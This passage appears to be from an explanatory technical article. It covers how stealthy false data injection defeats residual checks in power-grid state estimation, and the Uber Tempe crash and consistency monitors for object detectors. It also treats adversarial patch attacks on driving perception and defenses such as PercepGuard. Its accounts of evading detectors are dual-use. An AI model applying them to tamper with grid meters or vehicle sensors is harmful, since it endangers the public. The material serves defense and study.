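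Liu and colleagues found that changing four meters was enough in all five of their test grids, which had between 9 and 300 nodes, if the attacker could choose the meters. So few are needed because each meter depends on only a few nearby parts of the grid. If a single line connects a node to the grid, for example, a change in the node's voltage angle affects only the readings at the two ends of that line and the power entering the grid at the two nodes the line connects.

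An attacker who can't choose which meters to compromise needs many more. With a random 30% of the meters, the researchers could construct an undetectable attack about 60% of the time in the 300-node grid and 10% of the time in a 118-node one. Falsifying a particular quantity is also harder than falsifying whichever is easiest, although 27 meters were enough to falsify any single voltage angle in the 300-node grid.

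The proof covers only the linear model, and the real equations are nonlinear. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) concludes that nonlinearity helps the operator unless the attacker knows the estimated state, x̂. If h(x) is the nonlinear function that gives the readings for state x, the attacker has to add h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings to leave the residual unchanged, and calculating this requires both h and x̂.

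Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, argue that an attacker does not need even this knowledge. The readings that obey the laws of power flow form a curved surface in the space of all possible readings. A residual test measures how far the readings are from that surface, so it cannot distinguish one point on the surface from another. An attacker can try to learn the surface from past readings, using a neural network that compresses and reconstructs the data. Xiao and Weng prove that an ordinary network of this kind can still produce readings that break the physical laws, so they built the general form of the power-flow equations into theirs. They tested it on simulated grids of 14 to 200 nodes.

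The attacker still needs to be able to read past measurements and change new ones. But grid operators can't rely on keeping H secret if an attacker can use old data in its place, especially as operators increasingly send such data to outside companies for analysis. According to Xiao and Weng, the chi-square test is still the most widely deployed detector of bad readings.

### Protected meters and independent measurements

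Protecting the right meters can block the attack, because any meter the attacker can't change must have a zero entry in Hc. In the junction example, protecting only the incoming meter is not enough, since the attacker can add 6 to one outgoing reading and subtract 6 from the other, giving 100, 66 and 34. Protecting the incoming meter and one outgoing meter blocks the attack, because those two readings determine the third.

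In general, the operator has to protect enough meters to determine the whole state from those meters alone, so that the only c that leaves their readings unchanged is zero. This takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns, which in the 300-node grid means 299 well-chosen meters out of 1,122. Protecting fewer can still force an attacker to tamper with more of the unprotected meters. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) reviews early methods for choosing the key meters and notes that some of them considered only the linear model.

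Operators can also add measurements from a separate source. Phasor measurement units, for example, measure voltage angles directly, so the control centre doesn't have to infer them from power flows. Mathematically, though, a new instrument only adds a row to H. It helps if the attacker can't alter its readings, but a second meter on the same compromised network may add nothing. Phasor units also need very precise timing, commonly from GPS, and Psiaki and Humphreys list grid monitors among the equipment that false satellite signals could disrupt.

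A second measurement provides better independence when it is hard to fake along with the first. Small drones often have to broadcast their identity and position by radio, and anyone can put false coordinates in such a message. It is harder to also make the signal arrive with the right strength for those coordinates. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) uses received signal strength to estimate the transmitter's location, and applies the Kalman filter's chi-square statistic to detect a mismatch with the reported position.

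### Changing the grid

Another defence is to change H so that the attacker's copy is out of date. Some transmission lines have devices that adjust their reactance, the property that largely determines how power divides between parallel lines. Suppose the two outgoing lines in the example lead to the same substation, and their reactances split the power 60 to 40. The false readings of 110, 66 and 44 keep that ratio. If the operator adjusts the lines to split the power evenly, the true readings become 100, 50 and 50. An attacker who still adds 10, 6 and 4 then produces 110, 56 and 54, but the last two readings should now be equal.

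With a typical meter error of 1 unit, however, the chi-square statistic for these readings is only 2, below the 1% threshold of 9.21 for two spare readings, so the test would still miss the attack. If the attacker added 50, 30 and 20, the statistic would be 50 and the test would catch it. The operator can expose smaller attacks by changing the lines more, but this moves them further from the settings that deliver power most cheaply. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes this trade-off. Its method also varies the neural networks that look for attacks. In simulations, these networks were up to 94.2% accurate at detecting attacks designed to fool such networks.

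Changing the grid helps only until the attacker learns the new H. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) notes that existing schemes mostly choose a single plan for each operating condition. If the same conditions repeatedly produce the same settings, an attacker with access to past readings may be able to learn those settings.

### Learned detectors and checks over time

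Several recent detectors rely on the errors an attacker makes when learning the grid from data. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the physical rules that link the flows around each closed loop of lines. In simulated grids of 14 to 118 nodes, adding these rules separated false readings from normal ones better than methods based on data alone. But in the linear model the loop rules follow from H, so an attack built with exact knowledge of H would also satisfy them.

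Operators also switch lines in and out, so a detector trained on one layout may fail on the next. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) trained a rule on one layout of each of four test grids, then tested it on other layouts. The rule's average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real, stayed above 0.98. On a 14-node grid, detectors that learned from the raw readings or from the full list of residuals did not transfer. These results are strong against attacks generated by neural networks, but they don't show how often the alarm would be false on a working grid, because an F1 score depends on how common attacks are in the test data, and real attacks are rare.

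Checks over time use information that a single set of readings doesn't contain. If the flow into the junction normally changes by no more than 2 units between readings, a jump from 100 to 110 is suspicious even when all three meters agree. But an attacker can evade this check by changing the readings gradually, much as the satellite spoofer moves its victim's position. Adding half a unit at a time reaches 110 after 20 readings without any unusual jump.

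Detecting such ramps requires a longer memory or an independent forecast of demand. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that neural networks trained on sequences of readings have detected both sudden and gradual attacks with high accuracy in simulation. The review adds that attackers can also use machine learning and adapt to these detectors, so researchers still need to test the detectors against adaptive attackers.

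## The Tempe crash and consistency rules for object detectors

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software kept changing her label, and nothing in the car treated those changes as a fault. Researchers now check for this kind of error with short rules about what a detector may report from one moment to the next.

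### What the car's software recorded

The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental Uber driving system and a human operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The software combined lidar, radar and camera data to detect objects, and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".

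The software used an object's label to predict where it would go. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, and combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, which were the evidence that it was moving.

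| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
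| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Even a steady label might not have led it to predict her path correctly. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had held long enough for the software to use a little of her tracking history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

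The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and each label was plausible on its own. The contradiction appeared only across successive labels, since a real vehicle does not turn into a bicycle.

Her position also contradicted the predictions that she would stay still. A tracker could mistake a walking person's movement between two frames for noise, but after two seconds the person is almost 3 metres from the predicted position. To detect this, the software needed to compare her position with where she had been a second or two earlier, but it discarded that information every time it changed her label.

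### The one-second pause

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds it had relabelled her as a bicycle in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible. It classed the situation as an emergency, meaning that avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk (the rate of change in braking) above 5 metres per second cubed.

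In an emergency, the software delayed its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software could verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake fully to soften the impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her.

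By the time the pause began, the car could not have stopped before the point of impact within its braking limits. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph, and stopping in that distance takes a constant deceleration of 8.4 metres per second squared. Braking immediately as hard as the limits allowed would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, mostly because the jerk limit made the braking force build up slowly. With a jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

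Uber adopted that higher limit after the crash. It also removed the pause, let the system brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and had the system keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Volvo's emergency braking, which had switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, now stayed on.

Uber then ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the new version correctly labelled the pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before that impact. The new version also had other changes, so the simulation does not show how much the preserved history contributed. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies, but at the time it was testing only at 25 mph or less on a one-mile loop.

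### Would an alarm about the label have come in time?

Suppose the car had raised an alarm whenever an object's label changed four times within two seconds. The lidar label changed 4.2 seconds before impact, several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, and again at 2.6 seconds. The alarm would have sounded no later than 2.6 seconds before impact. At a steady 45 mph, or 20.1 metres a second, the car would then have been about 52 metres from the point of impact.

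Under the jerk limit in force at the time, the brakes would have taken 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The stopping distance has two parts:

While braking builds up: 20.1 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 = 25.9 metres, with the speed falling to 15.2 metres a second

At full braking: 15.2² / (2 × 7) = 16.5 metres

The total is about 42 metres, so the car could have stopped with roughly 10 metres to spare. The real margin was slightly smaller, because the car was already slowing for a turn and was probably closer to 50 metres away. This calculation assumes that the alarm triggered full braking at once. With the one-second pause, the car would have covered another 20 metres before braking and would have reached the point of impact at about 27 mph.

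The calculation leaves out how often such an alarm would sound on an ordinary drive, which nobody has reported for Uber's system. A small example suggests it could sound very often. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) cite Tempe as a reason to require that an object get a label within a second and keep that label until the object disappears. They ran an object detector on six frames of street video from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and applied this rule to the results. One tracked object was labelled cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian and cyclist. The label changed four times in less than 0.2 seconds, partly because the tracking mixed up people who were close together.

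An alarm here would be correct, since some of the labels or identities were wrong. But a car that made an emergency stop at every such alarm would be undrivable. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule to require the right label in only four frames out of five. This sequence would still fail, because "cyclist" appears in only three of any five consecutive frames.

A milder response would make false alarms less disruptive. An unstable label shows that the software cannot reliably classify the object, but the object's measured position may still be reliable. The car could ignore the label, predict the object's path from its recent positions alone, and ease off the accelerator. Uber's decision to keep the position history has much the same effect without an alarm.

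### Model assertions

Kang and colleagues, who also cite the Tempe crash, helped introduce such rules into machine learning. Programmers have long used assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a condition holds at that point in the program. A model assertion does the same for a trained model. It is a short function that takes the model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score, where zero means it detected nothing wrong. One example checks the boxes that a lidar detector has drawn around objects and counts those that overlap no box from the camera.

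Many of these rules have the same form, so the researchers built an interface that generates them. A developer supplies three things:

- a function that gives each output an identity, such as the name of a person on television or the track of a car
- a function that lists the attributes that should stay the same for that identity, such as a car's class
- a time T, within which the identity should not both appear and disappear

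The software then flags any attribute that changes and any identity that comes and goes too quickly. For an object like the one in Tempe, the identity would be the track and the attribute would be the label. The interface also proposes the most common value as a correction for an inconsistent attribute, and it can fill in a missing box by averaging the object's positions in nearby frames.

To measure precision, the share of alarms that point to a real error, the researchers inspected 50 random alarms from each rule.

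| Rule | What triggers it | Alarms caused by a model error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object vanishes and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present too briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Lidar and camera detections do not match | 98% |
| News | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 100% |
| Heart rhythm | A diagnosis switches and switches back within 30 seconds | 100% |

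The other flicker and appear alarms came from the frame-matching code. These are good results for rules that each took at most 60 lines of code, but precision doesn't measure how many errors a rule misses or how many alarms it raises per hour. The television footage was known to be problematic before the test, which made real errors easier to find.

The rules found mistakes in human labels, which software normally treats as certain, as well as the detector's high-confidence errors. This makes them useful for choosing training data. The usual method asks people to label the images on which a model is least confident, so it misses confident mistakes. Kang and colleagues instead chose images that had triggered a rule, and favoured the rules whose alarms had fallen most after the previous round of training. Their method reached a target accuracy on a night-time street video with 40% fewer labels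 than selecting images at random or by low confidence.

The automatic corrections improved the detector without any new human labels. After training on 1,000 additional frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule, its mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9. This standard score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector finds and places objects. The improvement matters because a detector could also satisfy the flicker rule by missing the car in every frame, which would lower the score.

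Most of this evidence concerns finding errors in stored data and improving models between versions. The researchers said they had not thoroughly evaluated the rules in real-time systems, where a car would have to act on each alarm.

### When an object is allowed to disappear

A flicker rule can raise a false alarm when one object passes in front of another. Suppose a van 5 metres long drives past a pedestrian at 10 metres a second. It hides the pedestrian for about half a second, or five frames at ten frames a second. A rule that forbids gaps shorter than one second would flag the detector, even though the detector correctly reported only what the camera could see and the gap does not violate object permanence.

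*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) uses a rule that if the detector is more than 80% confident in an object away from the edges of the image, it must also have detected that object in the previous frame with at least 70% confidence. Exempting the edges prevents false alarms when objects enter or leave the camera's view. But the rule makes no exception for objects that were hidden, so a correct detection of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van breaks it, even though the car needs to react to the pedestrian at once.

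Hekmatnejad and colleagues add the missing test. They write their rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, next or eventually. In simplified notation, their rule for disappearing objects is:

□ ∀x ((confident(x) ∧ away_from_edges(x) ∧ ○ gone(x)) ⇒ occluded(x))

The square means "in every frame", ∀x means "for every object x", and the circle means "in the next frame". If the detector finds an object with high confidence away from the edges of the image, and the object is missing from the next frame, then another object must be hiding it. The object counts as hidden if its box overlaps another object's box, either in the same frame or between one frame and the next.

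Overlapping boxes do not show which object is in front. If a pedestrian walks in front of a parked van and the detector loses them, their box overlaps the van's, so the rule treats the pedestrian as hidden by the van and misses the failure. The opposite error can occur when a pedestrian walks behind something the detector has no label for, such as a tree or a wall. No box overlaps theirs, so the rule raises a false alarm. Measuring the distance to each surface, for example with lidar, would help in both cases.

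The researchers tested the rule on KITTI's human-made labels, treating them as a detector's output. They found inconsistent labels for heavily hidden objects in 17 of the 21 video sequences. In one 390-frame sequence, the monitor took less than two seconds to find three frames in which a car's label did not fit the others. The rule can therefore find mistakes in a widely used dataset, but this test doesn't show how well it would work on a detector's output in traffic.

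Their monitor works on recordings, but Balakrishnan and colleagues built one that runs alongside the detector and tested it in a driving simulator with up to ten other moving objects. With ten objects in view, it took about half a millisecond per frame to check a rule, which is fast enough for a car. They did not report how many errors the monitor caught.

Another of their rules requires an object's boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30%. Whether a correct detection passes depends heavily on the frame rate. A pedestrian half a metre wide who walks sideways at 1.4 metres a second overlaps their previous position by 72% at ten frames a second. At two frames a second, they move 70 centimetres between frames and no longer overlap that position, so the rule would flag every correct detection of them.

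### How trackers carry hidden objects forward

A tracker usually links detections from one frame to the next, so it has nothing to link when an object is hidden. The simplest remedy is to keep predicting the object's position from its last known speed, with growing uncertainty. *Object Permanence Filter for Robust Tracking with Interactive Robots* (2024) adds explicit permanence rules to tracking for robots that work with people, where a hand often covers the object the robot needs to follow.

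Assuming that a hidden object keeps moving at a constant rate works poorly when something picks it up and carries it. Some trackers learn to handle this from videos in which people have labelled the hidden object's position. In *iSEE*, Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) trained a tracker without any labels. Their system stores each object's appearance and position separately. It also measures how strongly the current image supports each object's presence, relative to the strongest support for that object in earlier images.

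When that support falls below a threshold near the object's last position, the system freezes the stored appearance so that it doesn't overwrite a ball's appearance with that of the cone now covering it. It keeps updating the position by following whatever is visible where the object vanished, so if the cone slides away, the ball's estimated position moves with it. Normal tracking resumes only when the support rises above a second, higher threshold, so that a brief glimpse of the object doesn't restart it too early. The system learns to track hidden objects by comparing each one's estimated position with where it reappears.

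On computer-generated videos in which cones cover and carry objects, the system matched a reappearing object to its earlier identity after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for the method it was based on. It also located hidden objects nearly as well as a leading tracker trained with labels. But it still lost the identity about one time in seven, in scenes much simpler than a street.

A tracker that always keeps objects after the detector loses them satisfies object permanence by design, even when it is wrong. If a pedestrian gets into a parked car, the tracker may keep a phantom pedestrian beside it. Comparing the estimated position with what the sensors can see can catch this error. An undetected pedestrian may be hidden behind a van, but if the tracker places them on open road in clear view and the detector finds nobody there, either the tracker or the detector is wrong.

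### Testing modules against each other

In the Tempe data, the sensors disagreed with each other, in addition to the changes over time. Radar labeled the object "vehicle" at 5.6 seconds, and lidar labeled it "other" at 5.2. The data would have passed a check for whether both sensors had found an object, but would have failed a comparison of their labels almost immediately.

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) organises such comparisons into a network called a temporal diagnostic graph. Each node is one module's output at one time, such as the camera's list of obstacles, and each connection is a test that passes or fails. A test between camera and lidar fails if only one of them detects an object that is within both fields of view. Other connections compare each module's output with its own previous output and with the previous outputs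 of other modules.

The pattern of passes and failures can sometimes identify the faulty module, but with n nodes it cannot be guaranteed to identify more than (n − 1) / 2 faults. Camera, lidar, radar and the module that fuses their results make four nodes, so the limit is one fault. The researchers built a graph linking two consecutive moments, which could identify two faults. A camera that fails at both moments counts as two faults, however, so the gain is smaller than it sounds.

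They tested the method in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The scenario copied a 2020 crash in Taiwan, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into an overturned truck. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70% of the runs that included it, which led to 14 collisions. The monitor rated a disagreement as severe if it concerned an object in the car's own lane, and as minor if the object was elsewhere on the road.

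| Scenario | Severe alarms before a real collision | Severe alarms with no collision ahead | Cases with minor alarms but no collision | Average time from failure to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 100% | 0% | 43% | 4.2 s |
| Night | 99% | 1% | 4% | 3.7 s |
| Rain | 92% | 8% | 50% | 4.0 s |
| Traffic | 95% | 5% | 68% | 4.1 s |

The researchers concluded that the monitor would have prevented nearly all the collisions. But the two figures for severe alarms add up to 100% in every row, so they appear to give the share of severe alarms that were justified, not the share of collisions caught. Half the runs had an overturned truck in the car's lane. Such obstacles are rare on real roads, so a much larger share of severe alarms would be false there. In the rain, Apollo sometimes mistook wet road for an obstacle. These alarms correctly indicated a perception error, but stopping the car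 for them was a mistake.

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the GPS readings for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, and the monitor detected every such fault. It never correctly identified the faulty modules when it used only one moment at a time, but it did so 46% of the time when it compared two consecutive moments. It failed in the other cases because the false GPS reading also corrupted the car's estimated position. That made two faulty modules, and with this graph the monitor was only guaranteed to identify one.

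### Learned features and objects that nobody detected

All these rules depend on a detector that turns images into labelled boxes, and some conditions are hard to express with boxes. To check that a robot "is holding the cup until it reaches the shelf", an engineer would normally have to train another model to recognise holding. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network produces from images. Similar scenes tend to get similar numbers. The engineer supplies example images of the condition, and the monitor treats the condition as true when the current image's embedding is close enough to that of an example.

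In one example, the rule is that the robot must not yet have grasped an object. Four consecutive frames have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from the example images. With a threshold of 0.409, the first three frames satisfy the rule and the fourth, in which the robot grasps the object, breaks it.

The threshold can be set to catch more events or to raise fewer false alarms. In a simulated driving task, a more cautious threshold let the monitor recognise 93% of target events instead of 83%, but precision fell from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor's average F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small model that answered questions about the images. The monitor also got the order of the steps right in four of five recordings. In the fifth, the embeddings of different steps were too similar.

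This allows many more conditions to be checked, but a failed check is weaker evidence of an error. If two boxes for the same car are 20 metres apart, at least one is wrong, but if an embedding is slightly too far from an example image, the robot may have made a mistake or the network may represent that scene differently.

A more basic problem is that consistency rules need detections to compare. The Tempe system detected the woman repeatedly, so its labels could contradict one another. If a detector never finds a pedestrian, its output can be perfectly consistent, because there is no track to flicker and no label to change.

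In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) look for signs of such omissions inside the detector. They summarise the activity of its internal layers over four consecutive lidar frames, and train a small network to predict from this summary whether the detector has missed an object in the area ahead of the car. On 150 test scenes, the monitor gave a frame with a missed object a higher score than a frame without one 70.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a single-frame version. The detector's own confidence did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more high-confidence detections.

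Using several frames therefore helped, but only slightly. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, the monitor also had to raise an alarm on 76% of the frames without one. About 15% of the test frames contained a missed object, so only about 18% of all its alarms would be correct. With a threshold that caught half of the frames with a missed object, about 27% would be correct.

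## Detecting attacks by comparing what an object looks like with how it moves

In Tempe, the label kept changing although nobody was attacking the car. An attacker can cause the opposite problem, a wrong label that stays the same. For example, a screen on the back of a car could show a pattern that makes the software in the vehicle behind it label the car a person in frame after frame. A rule against label changes would not flag this, but the supposed person would be moving along a highway at the speed of a car.

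*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller et al., 2023) presents a monitor called PercepGuard. It predicts what an object is from its track alone and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label.

### How PercepGuard works

PercepGuard describes each box in a track with four numbers: the horizontal and vertical positions of its centre, its height and its width. Boxes around people are usually taller and thinner than boxes around cars, and they also move differently. A pedestrian on the pavement appears near the middle of the image when far away and drifts to the side as the vehicle approaches, while a car ahead tends to stay in the middle.

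A recurrent neural network learns these patterns. It reads the boxes one at a time and keeps a running summary of the track. After each box, it gives a probability for every class, such as 78% car and 5% person. PercepGuard compares the most likely class with the detector's label.

A single frame often doesn't contain enough information to detect an attack. An object labelled "person" in the middle of the image could be a pedestrian crossing in front of a stopped vehicle, or a mislabelled car ahead of a moving vehicle.

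Man and colleagues trained and tested the network on bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks from BDD100K, a set of 40-second dashcam videos from the United States. Its accuracy levelled off after about five frames. They equate this to 0.17 seconds for a camera that takes 30 frames a second, but their videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. Five frames from a faster camera would show much less movement, so the real delay could be closer to a second.

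### Attackers who know about the check

The researchers assumed an attacker who knows exactly how the detector works and can change an object's appearance or interfere with the camera, but cannot alter the vehicle's software or internal network. In the main tests, the attacker tried to make the detector label a car as a person, which could cause the vehicle behind to brake hard on a highway.

They first simulated the attacks by altering a patch of each frame in the BDD100K videos. Attacks not designed to evade PercepGuard fooled the detector on 83% to 93% of objects, depending on the size of the patch, and PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of these successful attacks. It raised false alarms on 5% of unattacked tracks.

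An adaptive attack has to fool both the detector and PercepGuard at once. This is possible because the label and the boxes come from the same camera and detector, so a change to the image can affect both. PercepGuard caught 98.7% of adaptive attacks that used the smallest patch and 85.6% of those that used the largest, which would cover the back of most cars in the videos. When the attacker could alter more than half of the image, it caught 42%.

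### Why the vehicle's own speed helps

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, one behind the other. From the rear car, the front one barely seems to move. A person standing in front of a stopped car would also barely seem to move, so the track alone may not rule out a person. The vehicle's own speed does, because

object's speed = own speed + relative speed

If the vehicle is travelling at 30 mph and the gap to an object ahead is constant, the object is also travelling at 30 mph, which is too fast for a person. To pass the object off as someone walking away at 3 mph, an attacker would have to make the gap appear to close at 27 mph. From 20 metres away, the object's bounding box would then have to grow to about two and a half times its height within a second. Alternatively, the attacker could falsify the speed sensor as well. Either way, the attacker has to change several linked quantities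 and keep them consistent.

Man and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, giving the network the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed. All the attacks in this table were adaptive and used the largest patch.

| What the attacker falsifies | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 72.7% |

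Falsifying the lidar's relative-speed readings made little difference, probably because the network can also infer relative speed from how fast a box grows or shrinks. The vehicle's own speed is harder to infer from the boxes, so falsifying readings from the vehicle's speed sensor did more damage. But that attack is difficult because it requires equipment within a few centimetres of the vehicle.

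Some of the rise from 85.6% to 99%, which the researchers attribute to adding speeds, may come from the change of data, because the lower figure is from real videos with five classes of object and the higher one is from simulation with three. The drop when the attacker falsifies the speed sensor is better evidence that speeds help, because the data stayed the same. Adding speeds did not reduce false alarms, which stayed at about 8% in the simulator.

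### Trials with real vehicles

For the physical trials, the researchers mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashcam. In other runs, they used a small projector in the following car. They drove around a parking garage and, at night, a campus street. Some attacks showed ordinary pictures of people or stop signs, and others used patterns designed to fool the detector.

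PercepGuard, now using the vehicle's speed, caught 43 of the 45 attacks that fooled the detector. In both misses, the screen showed pictures of people and the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. A wrong label is also less dangerous at that speed.

The trials provide less evidence about adaptive attacks. The reported percentages suggest that only about half a dozen of the 45 were adaptive, and the screen was only big enough for the smallest patch, which had rarely beaten PercepGuard in simulation either. The boxes also jumped around more in the physical attacks than in simulation, which made the attacks easier to detect.

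### Four false alarms in 40 seconds

A false-alarm rate of 5% per track would be a serious problem on a busy road. The BDD100K videos contain about 130,000 tracked objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds each, or 81 per clip. A 5% rate would produce about four false alarms per clip, or 365 an hour. If an attack happened once in 1,000 hours of such driving, there would be about 365,000 false alarms for each attack.

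This estimate is rough because the 130,000 objects include classes that Man and colleagues did not test, and some tracks may be too short to check. It could also be too low, because the 5% appears to come from judging each track once. In use, PercepGuard would repeat its check with every new frame, so a long track would have more chances to cause a false alarm.

Checking only the objects that matter most would help. If one track in 80 is directly ahead of the vehicle, and the vehicle responds only to alarms about those tracks, the number of alarms it responds to falls to between four and five an hour. That rate might be tolerable if the vehicle responds by leaving a larger gap, but not if it makes an emergency stop.

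The false alarm rate can also rise in a new setting. It rose to 17% when the researchers trained PercepGuard in the simulator and tested it on real videos. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency*, a 2026 paper on a rival method, reports that PercepGuard detected 86.3% of attacks on nuScenes, another driving dataset, with a false alarm rate of 23.6%. At that rate, a clip with 81 tracks would produce about 19 false alarms, though the rival researchers may not have tuned PercepGuard as well as its designers would have.

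### Newer checks on movement

The rival method, from *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), compares probabilities instead of only the most likely class. One classifier judges an object's appearance and another judges its movement. If they give a class the probabilities p and q, the object's score is

E = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

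where the sum covers all the classes. The score is zero when the classifiers agree exactly. If appearance gives 80% car and 20% person while movement gives 60% and 40%, the score is 0.196, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2. If movement gives 55% and 45%, the score is 0.30 and the alarm sounds, even though both classifiers still favour "car".

The system also uses the small, rapid shaking of the boxes, which trackers usually discard as noise, because attacks tend to increase it. When the system detects an attack, it replaces the detector's label with the one that the movement suggests. On nuScenes, with large patches, it detected 93.5% of attacks and recovered the right label in 92.1%, with false alarms on 4.1% of unattacked samples. Against the most effective adaptive attack, detection fell to 76.1% and false alarms rose to 12.5%. The rise in false alarms is puzzling because they involve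 objects that were not attacked.

Sharp braking in ordinary driving can also briefly raise a vehicle's score to or above the threshold. A non-adaptive attack typically keeps the score high for many frames, so requiring a persistently high score would avoid some of these false alarms. Bicycles and pedestrians are harder to check than buses and trucks because their normal movement is more erratic.

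Other systems use more evidence about each object. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines an object's fixed features, its behaviour and its relations to other objects in one graph. In the same nuScenes comparison, it detected 91.5% of attacks with 8.8% false alarms. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) locates an object's parts and checks that they behave consistently over time. The paper reports 96.8% detection with 3.3% false alarms, and that adaptive attacks needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers.

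### Agreement between vision tasks and between cameras

Checks on movement need several frames, but two vision models can be compared on a single image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Two findings match if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example by at least 50%. The consistency score is

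C = 2 × matches / (objects from detector + objects from segmentation)

If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight, and six match, the score is 12 / 18 = 0.67. A low score triggers the alarm.

The researchers tested 30 pairs of models on clean and attacked versions of 1,000 BDD100K images. The best pairs gave an attacked image a lower score than a clean one 99.9% of the time. These were pairs of similar models, which are more likely to fail together. When they did, they made different mistakes, so their outputs no longer matched.

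An adaptive attacker can try to make the mistakes match. For one pair, this raised the average score of attacked images to 0.52, compared with 0.10 for an attack on the detector alone and 0.91 for clean images. The check still ranked an attacked image below a clean one about 95% of the time. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how many false alarms to expect at a threshold that catches most attacks.

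*AD$^2$* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses three cameras with overlapping views. Its network compares the three images with one another and with the previous three, then classifies the current images as clean or as showing one of three types of attack: blur, electromagnetic interference or added ghost objects. It made no mistakes on 4,450 samples from a driving simulator.

However, the network had trained on the same three attacks, and the researchers did not test it against adaptive ones. It may also have learned to recognise the attacks by their appearance. The test counted a clean frame after an attacked one as clean, and two attacked frames in a row as an attack, so a network that only measured change between frames could not have scored perfectly. A perfect score also does not guarantee a negligible false-alarm rate. Even if the 1,780 clean samples were independent, zero false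 alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, or about six false alarms an hour at one check a second.

*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* applies a similar idea to traffic signs and lights. It compares two fields of view, then takes a vote over successive frames. Voting can outweigh an error in one frame, but not a wrong label that persists in both views.

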